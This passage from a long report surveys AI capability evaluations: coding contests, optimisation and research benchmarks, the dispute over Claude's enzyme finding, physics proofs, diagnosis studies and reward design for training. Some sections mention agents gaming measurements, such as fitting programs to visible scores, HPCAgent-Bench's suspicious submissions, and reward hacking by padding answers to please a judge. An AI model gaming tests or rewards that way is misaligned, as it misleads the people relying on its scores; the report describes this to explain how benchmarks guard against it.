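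OpenAI sponsored the event in both years and entered its own system in exhibition matches. In 2025 its model led for most of the ten-hour heuristic contest but finished second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho. He had once worked for OpenAI, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division.

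OpenAI won both finals in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the algorithm final, which lasted seven hours.

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved in under an hour | Solved |
| B | 900 | Solved in under an hour | Solved |
| C | 1,500 | Solved in under an hour | Nobody solved it |
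| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours | Solved |
| E | 2,500 | Solved last | Nobody solved it |

The system scored 8,300 points. The best human, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300, which matches the combined points for problems A, B and D. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), contestants learned during the contest whether a solution was right, and each wrong attempt added five minutes to their time, which was used only to break ties. The system's failed attempts at D and E did not affect the ranking because it led by 4,000 points.

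The system had no internet access. Borys Minaiev, a former world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computation on each problem. He had expected it to solve all five problems, but found D and E much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. He said OpenAI could not have solved most of the five six months earlier.

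Both sides had the same amount of time, but OpenAI's system probably did more work in it. A thousand copies of a model running for seven hours, for example, would do 7,000 hours of work. The Decoder doesn't report how much computing power OpenAI used or what it cost. The match is therefore good evidence that a model can beat the best programmers in the same number of hours, but no evidence that it can do so for the same money.

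The heuristic final ran over two days. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) required at least five minutes between submissions and ranked the final programs on new inputs, so fitting a program to the earlier ones would not have helped. The organizers had also chosen a problem meant to favor people. Dębiak told Understanding AI that people would perhaps need at least a few more days to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

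AtCoder announced these matches beforehand, so OpenAI could not pick the problems or hide a defeat. Six problems are too few to measure reliability, but other contests had similar results. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams compete, OpenAI's systems solved all 12 problems, which no human team did. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the same event.

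### Improving a program against a score

The heuristic division resembles engineering work such as making a program faster when nobody knows how fast it could be. Google DeepMind built an evolutionary search system, AlphaEvolve, for problems of this kind. In May 2025 the company reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method needs 64, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49 when applied twice. A program can split larger grids into blocks and apply the new method repeatedly. For 1,024 × 1,024 grids, this takes (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, as many multiplications as Strassen's method.

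Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on about 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on roughly three-quarters of them, improved on it in about a fifth, and fell short on the rest.

By late 2026, general coding agents could do similar work without a specialised search program. An agent edits a program, runs it, reads the score and tries again. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 beat an expert's solution on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. It started each task with a working program and had up to 12 hours to change or replace it, using development data to measure progress. It beat the expert if its final program scored higher on separate hidden tests.

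Opus 5.5 won by more than five points on 72 of the tasks, so most of its wins were not marginal. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol won on 81 tasks, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61. Each model ran only once per task, which is not enough to rank the top two. It is also unclear how long the experts worked on their solutions, and an expert who wrote a program to get a result published may never have tried to raise its score by a few more points.

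Hidden tests matter because an agent that keeps reading its score can end up fitting its program to the visible cases. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, measures this as the score on the development cases minus the score on the hidden ones. It converts a raw result r to a common scale with

max(0, min(1, (r − b)/(c − b))),

where b is the result of the starting program and c is an estimated ceiling. The ceiling is exact for some tasks, such as solving every chess puzzle in a set. For most of the forecasting tasks it comes from a model or a reference solution. A program that beats such a reference gets the same 100% as one that equals it, so this scale can't measure how far a model exceeds the reference.

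*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) guards its speed tests by timing each program on new, secret inputs. It flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions as suspicious. When the researchers stopped showing agents their scores, the agents wrote slower programs, which suggests that the gains depend on this feedback as well as on what the model already knew.

Writing a program that works no longer distinguishes the best agents. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) gave 16 agents 32 tasks from supercomputing contests, and every agent produced correct programs for at least 26. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 32 right and made the programs 3.8 times faster on average (geometric mean). GPT-6.1 Terra also got all 32 right but scored lower overall than Kimi K3, which got only 28 right but achieved larger speedups.

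### How much the extra hours help

Human experts used to gain more from extra time than models did. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* tested agents built on 2024 models on scored research-engineering tasks. The agents were ahead of human experts after two hours but behind them after eight. They submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but most of these were no better than the starting program.

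More recent agents can benefit from longer runs, though with diminishing returns. *Infrathon* (2026) asked agents to speed up the software that trains and runs AI models. In a typical run that was already making progress by halfway, the second half added only about 2.5% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude. *Infrathon* also compared one long run with two runs half as long and four a quarter as long, using the same total processor time. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, but Claude did better with several shorter runs on three of them, perhaps because starting over let it abandon an early design that had stopped improving.

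*Singularity-Bench* (2026) describes how Opus 5.5 worked on the AI-building tasks where it matched or beat human baselines. It took measurements before choosing a design, had its main training run going after 44 minutes, compared versions using a quick score that tracked the final one, and planned its work around the deadline. A good engineer would do the same, but an agent that does it consistently for 12 hours may beat an expert's program even if the expert had all the same ideas.

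*FrontierCS 2* (2026) tests agents on work closer to an original contribution. Its creators took published computer science papers, deleted the code for each paper's main contribution and asked agents to write a replacement. For most tasks, the original code set the standard. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks, with five hours for each and no internet access. Two Gemini 4 models passed 26 each and Astra passed 22.

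These agents had advantages the original researchers lacked. The task gave them the surrounding code and indicated that a solution existed and roughly where it belonged. The paper may also have been in a model's training data. So a pass is good evidence that an agent can match researchers at writing the code, but weaker evidence that it can match them at coming up with the idea.

A fairer comparison would give experts the same tasks and hours, but that is expensive. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) has no human comparison because suitable experts were not available for long enough.

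### Games with unknown rules

All these tasks are in programming, which developers have trained models on heavily. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well models handle unfamiliar tasks. Each environment works like a small video game without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules by acting, then plan how to reach the goal. People can solve all of them.

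When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September the ARC Prize Foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness, which is the same for every company's model.

On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing context, the text available to a model as it works. A game can take many moves, and a model that loses track of a rule it has worked out has to discover it again. Better record-keeping could therefore account for much of the gap, although we can't tell from the two scores alone which feature mattered. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models, but someone using OpenAI's full system could get a result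 closer to the higher one.

Researchers disagree about how much of the progress is general. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning. The model turned some puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic trained the model on the test itself.

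Guanghan Ning tried to distinguish between the two explanations with Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, although it was well ahead of Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on the genre.

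Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Both explanations are probably partly right. If so, the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% overstates how much better models have become at handling new situations in general. Since the games need no special knowledge, even a perfect score would be little evidence of how models compare with experts.

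### What a contest leaves out

Ordinary software work often lacks the precise problem statement and carefully tested judge of a programming contest. SWE-bench is meant to be closer to ordinary work. It uses changes that developers made to real open-source projects, each paired with the tests that the change fixed. SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 such problems, was for a long time the standard measure of how well models could program.

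In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which is at least 16% of the full set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower a model's score and leaked problems raise it, so adding a few points would not correct the scores. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

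Newer tests suggest that much of the remaining difficulty comes from the size of the tasks. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) grades tasks by how much of a project they cover, and 12 models completed an average of 55% of the easy tasks, 20% of the medium ones and 7.4% of the hard ones. If every hard task had a 7.4% chance of being solved per attempt, four attempts would solve about 26% of them. Four attempts actually solved 10.2%, so most of the failures were on tasks that the models could almost never solve.

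These models included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and later models are better. But *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested a later model, Opus 5.5, on tasks where agents have to keep building on their own code, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. An early design choice can pass its own tests and still make a later step much harder, a problem that rarely matters in a seven-hour contest.

Scientists' own work is also harder for agents than one might expect from the 86 wins. Opus 5 completed 30.0% of the tasks in the science version of Terminal-Bench, compared with 10.5% for Opus 4.8. Researchers contributed its 70 tasks from their own fields. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), agents repair and extend scientific software of 10,000 to 100,000 lines, and the best agent solved 67.1% of the tasks in an hour each. An agent has to get the whole task right here, whereas in the 100-task test it starts with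 a working program and can collect small improvements.

OpenAI's internal figures show a similar spread. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves OpenAI's models to users. OpenAI, which won at AtCoder, therefore still needed people for most of this programming.

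More code also does not mean as much more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools had raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports. Simple arithmetic can account for a gap of this size. Suppose writing code takes a share f of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else. The rate of releases is then multiplied by

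1 / ((1 − f) + f/2.8),

which equals 1.3 when f is about 36%. The other 64% would be work such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what goes wrong. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, developers would release only about 1.6 times as much until that other work also became faster.

The calculation assumes that the extra activity was as useful as the earlier activity, which may be too generous. Some of it may have gone into code that nobody released. Downloads also did not rise in proportion to releases, so few people may have wanted some of the additional software.

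## Natural science and medicine, where results need experiments or patients

Lean can check a proof in minutes, but a biologist who wants to know what a gene does has to grow cells, run an experiment and often repeat it. This limits how many marked answers a model can learn from. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million marked solutions. If marking each one took a one-day experiment, a laboratory running a thousand at a time would need more than 14 years to mark them all. At $10 each, the experiments would cost $53 million.

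Experiments also give wrong verdicts. If that happens with probability e, the average difference in reward between a right hypothesis and a wrong one shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e. The number of experiments needed to detect the difference then grows roughly as

1/(1 − 2e)².

At e = 30%, that is about six times as many experiments. Noise also affects search. The best of a thousand noisy measurements is probably best partly by luck, so someone has to repeat it.

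### Substitutes for the experiment

A simulator can test millions of candidates a day, but only against the equations in it. A program that estimates how tightly a drug binds to a protein may not measure whether the drug is poisonous. In that case, training a model on the program's scores doesn't teach it to avoid poisons.

Past results are easy to reuse, but few fields have a collection like the one behind AlphaFold. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* points out that AlphaFold owes its strength to a specialised data source that people built up over decades. Journals also publish fewer failures than successes, and the result a language model is supposed to predict may already be in its training data.

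Automated laboratories run experiments with less human labour. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 reaction mixtures for Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. The task suited a robot because every experiment used the same procedure and produced a number. Interpreting a result can be harder. In 2023 researchers at the A-Lab in Berkeley reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the materials was new. The software had misread X-ray patterns, often mistaking known compounds for new ones. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London, quoted in an article on the Scripps News site, thinks robots are not close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks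 that a good student does almost instinctively.

Expert review is the remaining substitute. Experts can reject an idea that contradicts known results, but they can't tell by reading whether a new idea is true. They also make mistakes, even on questions with definite answers.

### Examination questions

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard to answer with a web search. People with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 got about 70% right, and o1 got 77%. By February 2026, Google was reporting 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and several stronger models have come out since, so scores on the test no longer separate the leading models.

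Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, has 2,500 questions in many subjects from nearly a thousand specialists. The best models scored below 10% at first, and Gemini 3.1 Pro later reached 44.4% without tools. The test's creators published no human score for the whole set. Nobody is a specialist in all its subjects, so a model with the highest total could still do worse than specialists answering questions in their own fields. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

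An exam question comes with the relevant facts, a guarantee that an answer exists and a required answer format. A researcher has to find a question worth asking, decide which measurements to trust and notice when the question rests on a false assumption. High exam scores are good evidence of knowledge and of reasoning over a few steps, but much weaker evidence of these research skills.

Harder questions narrow the gap somewhat. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) contains 50 theoretical physics problems whose answers had never been published, so a model could not have memorised them. A program marks only the final answer. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) reports that a top researcher needs about a day per problem. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and other tools, at first scored close to 90%. When the organisers gave it the human answers to compare with its own, it pointed out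 subtle errors in some of the human answers. The organisers rechecked and credited it with 49 of the 50. Each correct answer cost less than $3 in computation on average. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92% under the same conditions.

Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can only raise a score, because nobody reviews an answer that matches a faulty key. This probably made little difference, since two independent derivations seldom contain the same subtle error. Suvrat Raju, the Indian physicist who started the test, does not plan another. He says the participants had already supplied the hardest well-defined problems they could. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty answers, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it returns comments on almost all of them.

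On short calculations with definite answers, the best models match or exceed specialists for a few dollars. Other physics tests have had the same problem with answer keys. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts regrade the leading benchmarks and found broken evaluations and scores close to the maximum.

Scores are lower on problems that nobody has solved. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. Four other models judged that Astra solved 14.0% of them, or between 11 and 12. If those judges wrongly accepted even 5% of the failed attempts, almost four of the solutions would be false.

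### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA and that scientists later turned into a gene-editing tool.

Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents searched for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, beside the gene for an unusual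 enzyme. A partner gene lay next to them. Anthropic named the system ART.

People did the laboratory work. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the repeats produce separate short RNA molecules when the virus infects a *Staphylococcus* bacterium. This is good evidence that the virus uses them, but nobody knows what for, and no experiment has shown ART editing a gene. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding "preliminary" but said it might be a new gene-editing mechanism, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

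Parts of the system were already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that described such an enzyme in one of these viruses and a neighbouring stretch of DNA that codes for no protein. Anthropic claims that its new contribution was recognising the repeats, connecting them with the partner gene and seeing that the three belong together.

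Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even that. In *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which the Irish Times reprinted from the New York Times, he says his group had worked on the system for four years and had shared its research with Claude. He told CNN it was "essentially the same finding". He does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took the work. He says information about it might have reached the model in training, but he thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests.

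Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA sequence directly and recognising the repeats, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. That is fairly strong evidence of how Claude noticed the pattern in that session, but it doesn't rule out that something in training made Claude more likely to look there. Outsiders can't compare the two findings while Mestre's work is unpublished. If he is right, Claude found in a day something that specialists already knew, which is useful but does not put it ahead of them.

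Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and described the agents as good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts". Anthropic estimates that the search would have taken an experienced scientist weeks to months. The agents' clearest advantage over people here is therefore how much data they could examine closely.

### Hypotheses that laboratories have tested

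In 2025, Google's AI co-scientist, a system of several cooperating models, proposed that certain pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species by using tails from different viruses. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had already confirmed this in the laboratory but not yet published it. The system took about two days to reach a hypothesis that the group had spent years on. But the group's earlier papers contained important pieces of the answer, and Penadés already knew the answer when he framed the question. The case shows that a model can assemble a correct explanation from scattered findings, but it is weaker evidence that the model would have asked the question itself.

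FutureHouse's system Robin, also from 2025, proposed treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People ran the experiments it suggested, and it analysed the results and suggested more. It chose ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which helped retinal cells in a dish clear away debris. The drug has not yet been shown to work in patients with macular degeneration, and many drugs that work on cells fail at that stage.

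These two successes, like the announced results in mathematics, do not give a success rate. To compare a model with biologists, experimenters would have to test a random sample of hypotheses from each without knowing which came from the model.

### Physics that is consistent but may not be true

Models have advanced fastest in theoretical physics, where much of the work needs no laboratory. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer to a problem about gluons, the particles that bind atomic nuclei together, and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the physicist Andrew Strominger had been stuck on the problem, and he and his colleagues spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing it up. The result follows from a theory that experiments already support, so a correct calculation was enough to establish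 it.

Craig (2026), in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, worked on how to define the Standard Model mathematically. This theory describes the known particles and every force except gravity. Experiments have confirmed it over eighteen powers of ten in energy, but physicists have lacked a complete mathematical definition of it. They can define the strong force by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points. The weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and nobody knew how to put that difference on a grid while keeping gauge invariance, the rule that certain arbitrary choices of description must not affect the physics.

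The approach Craig used can keep the difference between left and right exactly, but it leaves a factor e^(iφ) undetermined for every configuration U of the force fields. The angle φ has to vary smoothly with U and give a consistent result when followed around any closed loop of configurations. Martin Lüscher had solved this problem for simpler forces of the same type as electromagnetism. Craig's proof extends Lüscher's result by comparing the grid with finer and finer grids.

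In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, a post by the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit, Craig says he proposed the strategy, revised it over several rounds with Astra and outside experts, and rewrote much of a proof that Astra had led. Woit notes that Craig, who is spending a year at OpenAI, had apparently never published on lattice theory before, which suggests that a model can supply expertise a physicist lacks. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice", according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). No one yet knows, for example, whether the theory behaves properly as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. The evidence that the Standard Model is true comes from experiments, and even a flawless proof would not add to it.

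A rigorous proof can also be about the wrong theory. In October OpenAI announced proofs that several theories of this kind exist mathematically, including what it called "a unified completion of the Standard Model". Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the theory in the manuscript contains no Higgs field, the field that gives many particles their mass. Physicists found the associated particle, the Higgs boson, in 2012. If he is right, the theory does not describe nature, even if the proof is sound.

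Gravity is a harder case because no accepted quantum theory of it exists. Chandrasekaran (2026) proposes one for empty space in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. He solves Einstein's constraints on the boundary of a region enclosed by two cones of light rays, then turns the remaining variables into quantum ones. He works at both Stanford and OpenAI, and spent months on the paper with Astra, using about 400 million tokens. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he has described his part in such work as choosing the question, setting the physical assumptions and judging the answers.

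One of his main checks is a process in which two gravitons, the supposed quanta of gravity, appear and disappear. The usual method expands the calculation in powers of Newton's constant G and gets infinity, while his version gives a finite number. A much simpler integral behaves the same way:

∫ from 1 to ∞ of dk / (k(1 + Gk)) = log(1 + 1/G).

At G = 0.01 the integral is 4.6, but the first step of the expansion sets G to zero inside the integral, which makes it infinite. Replacing 1/(1 + Gk) with e^(−Gk) also makes the integral finite, but its value is then 4.0. Both versions are consistent, and only a measurement could show which one describes the world.

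The preprint's other checks compare it with existing theory. It recovers Einstein's equations at low energies, as well as the Bekenstein–Hawking formula, which makes a black hole's entropy proportional to its surface area, and a known correction to that formula. Any quantum theory of gravity should pass such tests, but nobody has measured a black hole's entropy. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), an essay published days before the preprint, describes how general relativity earned acceptance. The theory explained a known anomaly of 43 arcseconds a century in Mercury's orbit, but physicists also wanted a new prediction. It predicted the bending of starlight, which astronomers tested during the 1919 eclipse. РБК-Україна's *400 млн токенів GPT-6* notes that it is still an open question whether Chandrasekaran's theory predicts anything measurable that would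 set it apart from its rivals.

The mathematics is in dispute too. The Russian technology site iXBT summarises a critique that the preprint takes a basic symmetry of general relativity as an axiom without proving that a consistent theory can satisfy all its axioms. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim denies that the work comes close to a quantum theory of gravity, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. Another physicist, Nirmalya Kajuri, was struck that it contains work that would once have taken years. Both can be right, since a model can speed up long calculations that do not lead to a quantum theory of gravity.

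### Diagnosis from written cases

Diagnosis is one of the easier parts of medicine to test, because there are old cases with known outcomes. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared early versions of o1 with physicians. On five written cases about what to do next, such as which treatment to start, the model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using their usual reference sources and 41% for physicians who could also consult GPT-4. Five cases are too few to represent medicine, and the scores depend on what the marking scheme rewarded.

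A more realistic part of the study used the records of nearly 80 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. At triage, when little information was available, o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one about two-thirds of the time, compared with roughly half the time for two experienced physicians. By admission, o1 did so about 80% of the time, and the better physician was within a few percentage points of it. The researchers had not selected the cases for being unusual, and the graders did not know which diagnoses came from the model. But o1 and the physicians worked only from text that other doctors and nurses had chosen to record, and the physicians could not examine the patients.

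*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which an AI system or a physician started with a short summary and chose which questions to ask and tests to order. Microsoft's system, using OpenAI's o3, reached the right diagnosis about 80% of the time. On a subset of the cases, 21 physicians averaged 20%. The journal picks cases because they are rare or confusing, and the physicians were generalists who could not use books, search engines or colleagues, so the result is better evidence about medical puzzles than about ordinary clinical practice.

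A model that diagnoses well alone may not help its users diagnose equally well. In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Bean and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap when 1,298 members of the public acted out medical scenarios. The models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%. Both randomised trials used older models and invented or past cases, so neither measured patient outcomes.

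### Studies with patients

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that warned them about possible mistakes as they filled in the patient's record. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and it was assisting clinicians, so the study can't show how a reasoning model would do on its own.

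Patients' recovery differed much less. When the clinics followed up, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be chance. The number of patients a trial needs in each group to detect a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ is roughly

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. For 4.3% and 3.8%, that comes to about 24,000 patients in each group, all of whom the researchers would have to trace afterwards. Most people who visit a clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a much better diagnostician would have a small effect on this measure. By the time a trial of that size reports, developers may have replaced the model several times.

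## Professional work, forecasting, persuasion and writing

Most legal memos, market analyses and short stories are never judged against an outcome, as medical treatment can be when a clinic eventually learns whether the patient recovered. Two competent readers may also disagree about which of two drafts is better. Reinforcement learning still requires a numerical score for each answer, so developers derive one from human preferences, written standards or examples of good work.

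### Rewards without an exact answer

To build a preference model, people compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers train a separate model to give each answer a score s. Training adjusts the scores so that

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

predicts as well as possible how often people prefer answer A to answer B. With a one-point lead, A should win about 73% of comparisons. The score then serves as the reward for the model that writes the answers.

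A rubric is a checklist for one particular task. For a letter advising a tenant, the criteria might be that it gives the right deadline (weight 5), explains how to appeal (3) and avoids jargon (2). Another model, acting as judge, marks each criterion c as met (1) or not (0), and the reward is the share of the total weight w that the letter earns:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

A plainly written letter with the right deadline but nothing about appeals scores 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats RLVR as a special case in which the rubric's only criterion is whether the answer is correct. Partial credit also lets GRPO learn when no answer is fully right, because eight flawed letters will usually get different scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which combining exact marks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than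 using either alone.

Reference-based rewards need only one good answer per question. In *RLPR* (2025), the model reasons and answers, and the training program then replaces its answer with the reference and measures how likely the model finds it:

r = (1/n) × Σ P(reference token i | question, reasoning, earlier reference tokens).

The method assumes that good reasoning makes the right answer more likely. It averages the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of the reference answer, because multiplying them would sharply lower the reward for harmless differences in wording. Suppose the model gives four of five reference tokens a probability of 0.9 and the fifth, where it would have used a synonym, 0.01. The average is 0.72, but the fifth root of the product is 0.37. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), this reward ranks a good answer above a bad one about 90% of the time on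 general questions, compared with 69% for a model acting as checker and 61% for a rule-based program.

Training can drift towards whatever the judge likes, which is a form of reward hacking. If quality and superficial appeal vary independently among answers, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_a, and the judge's score is their sum, then the share of a rise in score that comes from quality is roughly

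σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_a²).

When appeal varies twice as much as quality, that share is one-fifth. *Checking the Checkers* separates judge error from specification error. Accepting an invented legal citation is a judge error, which a better judge would catch. A rubric that gives points for every citation has a specification error, so a letter padded with real but irrelevant citations will score well with any judge.

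Models trained with reference-based rewards drift towards the wording of the reference. In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for answers to which the model assigns a somewhat lower probability than the reference, as long as the gap stays below a limit. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score to 23.3%, from 16.3% with RLPR.

Human judges can reward only the improvements they recognise, and reference answers and rubrics are more restrictive. If an expert wrote the reference answer, reasoning that leads to a better answer earns no more reward than reasoning that leads to the expert's. A model can meet a rubric more consistently than the rubric's author would, but it earns no reward for strengths the author left out.

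### Whether practice in mathematics carries over

Developers would depend less on these imperfect rewards if reasoning learned on problems with exact answers also improved other work. The first evidence was mixed. When OpenAI announced o1, it reported that people comparing anonymised answers strongly preferred an early version of the model to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some language tasks.

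In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models and found that, for most of those strong in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using two methods. Reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over well, while training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks.

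Huang and colleagues collected results that partly agree with this. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a Qwen2.5 base model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 45.3% to 54.1%. Training the base model on 77,700 non-mathematical questions with RLPR raised it to 56.0%, so training on mathematics alone achieved most of that gain. However, the ordinary assistant version of the same model scored 54.5%, so much of the gain may have come from learning to answer questions in the expected way.

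All these tests have definite answers. On a writing benchmark, DARL beat RLPR by 3.35 points, but another 7-billion-parameter model graded the writing, so the result may reflect how that model scores writing more than what readers prefer. There is fairly good evidence that training on checkable problems improves reasoning about other checkable problems, but much less evidence that it improves work people have to judge.

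### Two measures of professional work

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and produced a finished piece for each, such as a report, spreadsheet or presentation. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared that piece with a model's without knowing which was which. In updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of these comparisons.

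The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on complete freelance projects, including 3D models, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Its 240 projects represent over 6,000 hours of paid work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI, which helped create the test. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

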